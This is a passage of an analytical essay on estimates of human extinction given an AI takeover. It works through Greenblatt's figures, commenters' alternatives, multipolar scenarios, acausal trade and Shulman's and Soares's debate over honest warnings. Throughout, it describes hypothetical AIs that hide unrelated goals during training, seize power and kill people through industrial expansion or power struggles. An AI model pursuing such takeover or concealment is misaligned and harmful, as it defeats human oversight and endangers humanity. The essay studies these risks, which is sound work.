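To get expected fatalities, Greenblatt adds the deaths in takeovers that people survive, where he expects about 35% of people to die:

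25% + 75% × 35% = 51%

Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures come close to it. Industry kills an average of about 14% of humanity without causing extinction, or 16% if all those deaths occur in the 85% of takeovers where industry doesn't cause extinction. The struggle for power kills 25% on average. Extinction accounts for 5 points of that, and the other 20 points amount to 21% of people in the takeovers where the struggle leaves survivors. Active motives add perhaps 3%. The chance of surviving all three is 84% × 79% × 97% = 64%, so about 36% die. Slightly more than half of the deaths Greenblatt expects therefore occur in takeovers that do not cause extinction.

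### Other people's numbers in the same calculation

Let *s* be the chance that the AIs have a slight motivation to spare people and *r* the chance that it isn't enough. Let *c* be the share of mass deaths from industry that are total, *a* the chance of extinction from active motives and *t* the chance of extinction from the struggle for power. Then:

P(mass death from industry) = 1 − s × (1 − r)

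P(extinction) = 1 − (1 − c × P(mass death from industry)) × (1 − a) × (1 − t)

Greenblatt's numbers are 85% for *s*, 15% for *r*, 60% for *c* (15 ÷ 25), 4% for *a* and 5% for *t*. With these numbers, the formula gives 24% instead of 22.5% because it leaves out his small allowance for AIs that don't want to expand quickly.

The table changes one of Greenblatt's numbers at a time and keeps the rest. The results come from the formula, and nobody named in the table has published them. Where a commenter gave no figure, the number illustrates their view.

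| What changes | Who holds a view like this | Extinction if 60% of mass deaths from industry are total | Extinction if all of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Greenblatt | 24% | 34% |
| Slight motivation 35% likely | Someone who accepts Greenblatt's estimate of AIs' own concern but expects nothing from trade | 47% | 73% |
| Slight motivation 12.5% likely | The Redwood reader (midpoint of 10–15%) | 58% | 90% |
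| Slight motivation fails half the time | The commenter who gave even odds that AIs would maximise their strongest motivation | 40% | 61% |
| Slight motivation fails 90% of the time | The commenter who compared AIs to someone buying peaches (no figure given) | 59% | 92% |
| Active motives cause extinction in 12% of takeovers | Nobody in particular; three times Greenblatt's figure | 30% | 40% |
| The struggle for power causes extinction in 20% | The commenter who thought this the likeliest route (no figure given) | 36% | 45% |

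The Redwood reader's view gives an extinction probability of either 58% or 90%, and 90% is much closer to what the view implies. The 60% came from Greenblatt's own mixture of AIs with no motivation to keep humans alive and AIs with too little. On the reader's numbers, AIs with no such motivation account for about 87 percentage points of the probability of mass death, and AIs with too little account for only 2, so nearly all of the mass death would be extinction.

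The same correction applies to someone who expects nothing from trade. On that view, the AIs would have no motivation to spare humans in 65% of takeovers, so this person should put extinction at around 70%, even if they agree with Greenblatt about everything else. Changes to *s* and *r* move the estimate further than any other single change that people have argued for.

Those two numbers matter equally, because people survive the industrial expansion only if the AIs are motivated to spare them and that motivation is strong enough. Most of the public argument has been about whether an AI would care at all. But the commenter with the peaches could accept Greenblatt's 85% and still be about as pessimistic as the Redwood reader, by believing that an AI weighing each galaxy on its merits would never choose Earth.

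In the comments on his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later raised his estimate for mass death caused by industry from 25% to maybe 35%. In the formula, either lowering *s* from 85% to about 76% or raising *r* from 15% to about 24% would produce this increase. He may not have meant either, given his new doubts about what counts as extinction.

### Why the inputs move together

Changing one input at a time understates how far apart two reasonable people's estimates can be, because a reason for lowering one input often applies to others. For example, doubts about how common kindness is lower the estimates for both concern and trade, as Greenblatt accepts. They also lower the chance that any concern would be strong enough to outweigh impatience.

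Someone moderately more pessimistic than Greenblatt on every point might assume a 60% chance of slight motivation, a 30% chance that it fails, an 80% chance that mass deaths from industry would be total, and 8% and 10% chances of extinction from the other two causes. Any one of these changes would raise the 24% estimate to between 27% and 36%, and together they raise it to 56%. Someone moderately more optimistic, with values of 95%, 5%, 40%, 2% and 2%, would get 8%. These two people would struggle to find the source of their disagreement because they don't differ greatly on any one step.

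Splitting the question into steps can also mislead. Yudkowsky uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for breaking an event into many stages, hedging on the probability of each, and multiplying until the event looks improbable. Critics usually raise it when someone splits doom into stages and gets a low number. In Greenblatt's calculation, though, the multiplied stages lead to survival: the AIs must care about people, care enough, not want people dead, and win without killing everyone. Hedging on each would make extinction look more likely than it is.

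Yudkowsky also warns that people don't adjust their estimates enough for the earlier stages having happened. Here the earlier stage is the takeover, and a forecaster may imagine a typical AI rather than the kind that would have taken over.

### What a takeover would tell us about the AI

The Redwood reader's low estimate of AIs' own concern for people depends on the AIs that take over being worse than AIs in general. The reader thinks many things would have to go right for an AI to care about people in a way that lasted after it became superintelligent. If developers managed all of that, the AI probably wouldn't take over, so if an AI does take over, its developers probably fell well short.

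Probability theory gives the size of the effect:

P(AIs care given takeover) = P(AIs care) × P(takeover given that they care) ÷ P(takeover)

In the invented cases below, three people all think there is a 60% chance that powerful AIs will care slightly about humans and a 20% chance of takeover. They disagree only about what would cause a takeover.

| Cause of takeover | Chance of takeover if AIs care slightly | Chance of takeover if they don't | Chance that they care, given takeover |
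|---|---|---|---|
| Something unrelated to whether AIs care | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Usually a bad failure of training | 10% | 35% | 30% |
| Almost always a severe failure of training | 2% | 47% | 6% |

If surveyed about takeover and about AI's values, these people would not disagree, yet their estimates of the probability of extinction given takeover could differ by tens of percentage points.

Greenblatt's view is close to the top row. He expects that aligning AIs well enough for commercial use would give them some slight concern for humans, though it might well not prevent a takeover. This reasoning fits AIs that take over with distorted versions of the intended aims better than AIs that hid unrelated goals throughout their training.

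If an AI took over, that would be stronger evidence against its caring deeply about humans than against its caring slightly. An AI that cared deeply about what people want would probably not seize power from them. But an AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans could take over and still keep them alive, so its concern gives it almost no reason to hold back. For slight concern to be rarer among AIs that take over, the training failures that lead to takeover would also have to tend to remove it. That is plausible, but nobody has much evidence for it.

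Conditioning on takeover changes the estimate less for people who think takeover is nearly certain. If the chance of takeover is 95% and the chance that AIs care slightly about humans is 60%, the chance that they care given takeover is at least about 58%, because at most 5 of those 60 percentage points can fall in futures without takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore reach their conclusion from a view about AIs in general. Christiano puts takeover at only 22%, so his view on extinction depends heavily on which futures make up that 22%.

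Conditioning on takeover raises the estimated chance of human survival in some ways. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are less likely to take over, so they should be rarer in worlds where a takeover happens. AIs too erratic to carry out a long plan should also be rarer in those worlds.

A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that many worlds with an all-powerful AI would have had an earlier, weaker one that tried to eradicate humanity and failed, and that discussions of an all-powerful AI should allow for this. It is hard to say whether this would raise or lower the estimate. A world that had survived one attempt would be better prepared, so only a stronger AI could take over, and a stronger AI has less need to kill. But every later AI would also know from the attempt that humans fight back.

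### Where the disagreement comes from

The table lists the questions that people who agree about takeover answer differently, and the part of the calculation each question affects.

| Question | Answers that lower the estimate | Answers that raise it | Input affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do AIs get their values? | Learning from people leaves some concern for them | Training produces drives that merely overlap with kindness | Chance of slight motivation |
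| One dominant AI or several? | One secure AI, or several that can make binding agreements | Several that race or fight | Chance that slight motivation fails; deaths in the struggle |
| How fast is takeoff? | So fast that the AI soon has nothing to fear from people | Slow enough that weak AIs have to fight for power | Deaths in the struggle |
| How do AIs make decisions? | They respond to offers from agents they will never meet | They consider only what their actions cause | Chance of slight motivation, through trade |
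| What counts as extinction? | Uploads and small remnants count as survival | They count as death | Share of mass deaths that are total |

#### How AIs get their values

A commenter on Soares's post asked why today's language models weren't significant evidence against his view, since they seem to care more than a little about humans. Soares answered that a model can know what people value without caring about it. The commenter replied that models learn human concepts from vast amounts of text before anyone trains them to behave well, which should make good behavior an easier target for that training.

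Soares conceded that language models don't raise the old worry about an AI to which humanity is completely foreign. He still worries that an AI will also learn many concepts close to the intended one, such as what humans *think* they want, and that training might attach its motives to the wrong concept. He compared this with monkeys, which pass on their genes quite well without any concept of genetic fitness. The commenter objected that monkeys can't understand that concept, whereas a language model can understand human values about as well as most people do.

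That objection is right about understanding, but an AI that understands several similar concepts could still pursue any one of them. However, an AI that pursued what people think they want might make a terrible future without killing everybody. Near-misses of this kind therefore give much stronger support to Soares's belief that the future would be lost than to his belief that everyone would die.

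In a related argument under the Redwood Research notes, one commenter said that people often move from "almost any goal is possible" to "any goal is equally likely". The commenter thought the second claim unrealistic because developers are deliberately trying to duplicate human minds. The reply was that developers grow AIs through a process they don't fully understand and can steer only outward behaviour. Both are fair descriptions of how companies train AI, but neither gives a probability.

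#### One AI or several

With several AIs, each with its own chance of caring about people, the result depends on whether one caring AI is enough to save humanity or one indifferent AI is enough to doom it. If ten AIs each independently have a 12.5% chance of caring slightly, there is a 74% chance that at least one does. If the AIs divide everything by treaty and the caring one can claim Earth, humanity's prospects are far better than with a single AI.

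If each of the ten AIs instead has an 85% chance of caring, the chance that all ten do is only about 20%. If any AI that doesn't care can build without limit and wreck the planet, humanity's prospects are far worse than with a single AI. Going from one AI to ten could therefore greatly improve the outlook under the Redwood reader's estimate or greatly worsen it under Greenblatt's. AIs trained by similar methods on similar data would not be independent, which would bring both results closer to the figures for one AI.

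MacAskill assumes the hopeful version when he argues that only a tiny fraction of AIs need to care a tiny amount about humans for humans to survive. He adds that an AI might keep a promise of safety that it made to win some people over, a motive that gets little attention elsewhere. Greenblatt worries that a few AIs seeking rapid expansion could decide the outcome, which fits the other version.

#### How fast takeoff is

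A commenter on Soares's post summarized the usual argument for expecting a single dominant AI. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a million minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann might use around $1,000 of electricity an hour. According to the argument, the first AI that could improve itself would get far ahead at little expense, and it would act as one agent. The commenter had seen good reasons for the electricity claim but wanted an argument that the AI would act as one agent, since a million copies might also compete and borrow one another's ideas.

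Another participant expected AI to take slightly more than three years to go from doing 20% of AI research to doing all of it. It would then take about six months to approach the limits of intelligence on ordinary supercomputers, though the participant had little confidence in that second figure. This participant put the chance of several groups of AIs competing at 80% at most, and thought even competing groups would very probably cooperate against humans. The other person in the exchange thought growth would be slowed much more by money, energy, robots, regulation and the AI's own difficulty in aligning its successors.

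The two camps' views on takeoff speed bring their estimates closer together. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, which should reduce deaths from fighting. Christiano expects powerful rivals and thinks conflict among them is the most likely cause of human extinction. If they swapped views on takeoff but kept their views on AI's values, Soares would have another reason to expect extinction and Christiano would lose his main one.

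#### How AIs make decisions

The Redwood reader broke the 10 to 15% chance of survival down into about 1% from the AI's own preferences, 1% from trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% from aliens, whether the AI trades with them acausally or expects to meet them. These add up to 7 to 12%, slightly less than the stated ceiling. Trade therefore accounts for almost all of the reader's estimated chance of survival, compared with about 60% of Greenblatt's. If both were convinced that AIs would never respond to offers of trade, the reader's estimate of the chance of extinction would rise to about 99%, and Greenblatt's to around 70%.

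The reader also thinks general kindness in the aliens would not be enough. They would have to be sad that humans in particular no longer existed, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. The reader thinks a non-negligible share of aliens would need to feel this, while Greenblatt thinks a tiny fraction of powerful beings would be enough if they spent a reasonable part of their wealth on it. The delay calculation supports Greenblatt on how many such beings are needed, but he has no evidence that any exist.

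#### What counts as extinction

If extinction includes cases where a remnant survives in shelters, Greenblatt's inputs give 34% instead of 24%, because every mass death caused by industry then counts. Tripling the risk from active motives would raise the estimate by less.

The definition has an even larger effect when the question is about existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment. Freitas-Groff (2023) expects this risk to lie between his figures for extinction and his much higher figures for how much of the world AI would control, so the definition can change the estimate more than any of his other assumptions.

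### Whether the number should change what anyone does

Greenblatt says that on typical worldviews, your actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether you expect a takeover to kill 25% or 90% of people, or on whether you think it has a 10% or a 90% chance of causing extinction. Levin agrees, though he expects far more deaths than Greenblatt does.

Christiano similarly finds the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable "whether it's 10% or 50% or 90%", and he cares about humanity building an excellent civilisation as well as surviving. He guessed that losing all control of the future with a 50% chance of dying is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance of dying. He considers this difference tiny compared with others, such as whether people believe a takeover could really happen.

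A commenter found this puzzling, because a 95% chance of death seems almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. The commenter worried that people who imagined all survivors of a takeover living long and happy lives might prefer that gamble to a permanent halt in AI development, which could mean dying of old age. Christiano answered that he objected to the simpler message because it was wrong, not because it was too alarming. He added that his 50% chance of death already included AIs whose preferences about humans were incompatible with human survival, and that he did not think outcomes much worse than death were closely related to misaligned AI.

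The commenter's worry is reasonable for people who mainly want to survive. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of humanity. Suppose that aligned AI would immediately end all these deaths, and that pausing development would remove all risk of takeover. If the chance of takeover is 22%, as Christiano estimates, and a takeover would kill half of humanity, going ahead would kill 11% of people on average. Someone who cared only about people now alive would then accept a pause of up to about 15 years. If a takeover would kill 95% of people, going ahead would kill 21% on average, and the longest acceptable pause would be about 28 years. Real AI would surely not end all deaths at once, so both figures are too low, but the second is still nearly double the first.

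The probability of extinction hardly matters to someone who mainly values the long-run future, because a takeover forfeits most of that future whether or not humans survive. Greenblatt and Soares both have this priority, as perhaps does much of the audience on LessWrong. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes thought the topic was rarely decisive, except for judging whether the thesis of the MIRI book was true. Another said the risk was unacceptable even under very optimistic assumptions. A third doubted that anybody knew enough to estimate the probability.

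Greenblatt also warns against taking comfort from a low estimate. He thinks it "totally insane" to depend on trade or on an AI's slight kindness, or to think they make the situation acceptable. A commenter on Soares's post went further, saying that people rely on helpful aliens once they have lost hope of solving the problem themselves.

#### Shulman and Soares on warning the public

Shulman thinks the number matters a great deal for honesty. Under Soares's post, he objected to Yudkowsky's near-certain warnings on podcasts and agreed with Christiano that they were probably false. He worried that such warnings could frighten people who care mostly about their own survival into supporting something they would otherwise care less about.

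Shulman was particularly concerned about motive. Soares says he cares much more about the galaxies, and the claim about death happens to persuade people to do what he wants. Shulman therefore thought Soares should check the claim as carefully as if it hurt his cause. He compared Soares to climate activists, who should not say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

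Soares rejected the charge. He said he hadn't thought deeply about the question because he mostly focuses on making the future of the physical universe wonderful. He agreed that he shouldn't say humanity would die if he expected people only to be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology forever, but he thinks that outcome is unlikely. Shulman replied that he had something similar in mind, though humans might just get a small share of the resources, and an AI could spare them the confinement and the primitive technology while giving up little.

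Soares also guessed that many people who say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and those they love would realise on reflection that they were mistaken. This is a weak defence because, even if he is right, people will hear the warning before they have reflected, and they will take "everyone dies" to be about their own lives.

There is some evidence that the message misled people. One reader of the exchange had believed that literally everyone would die in more than 90% of the outcomes from misaligned AI, and was surprised that so many commenters disagreed. The reader no longer knew what people meant by P(doom).

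Another commenter defended repeating the simple argument because newcomers get stuck on why an AI would hurt anyone. Greenblatt hoped they didn't get stuck there, since he thinks a takeover is obviously terrible whether or not it kills everybody. Someone giving an honest warning could say that a takeover would be terrible and present the chance of death as a separate, more uncertain claim.

Soares has said he is somewhat persuaded that it is potentially misleading to leave out the possibility that an AI might store people's minds, and that the AI or aliens might later run them in some altered form. Yudkowsky says he sometimes mentions people being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later, which he thinks covers most of the relevant hopes and fears without confusing people. Neither has adopted Christiano's view that a takeover may well leave many people alive on Earth.
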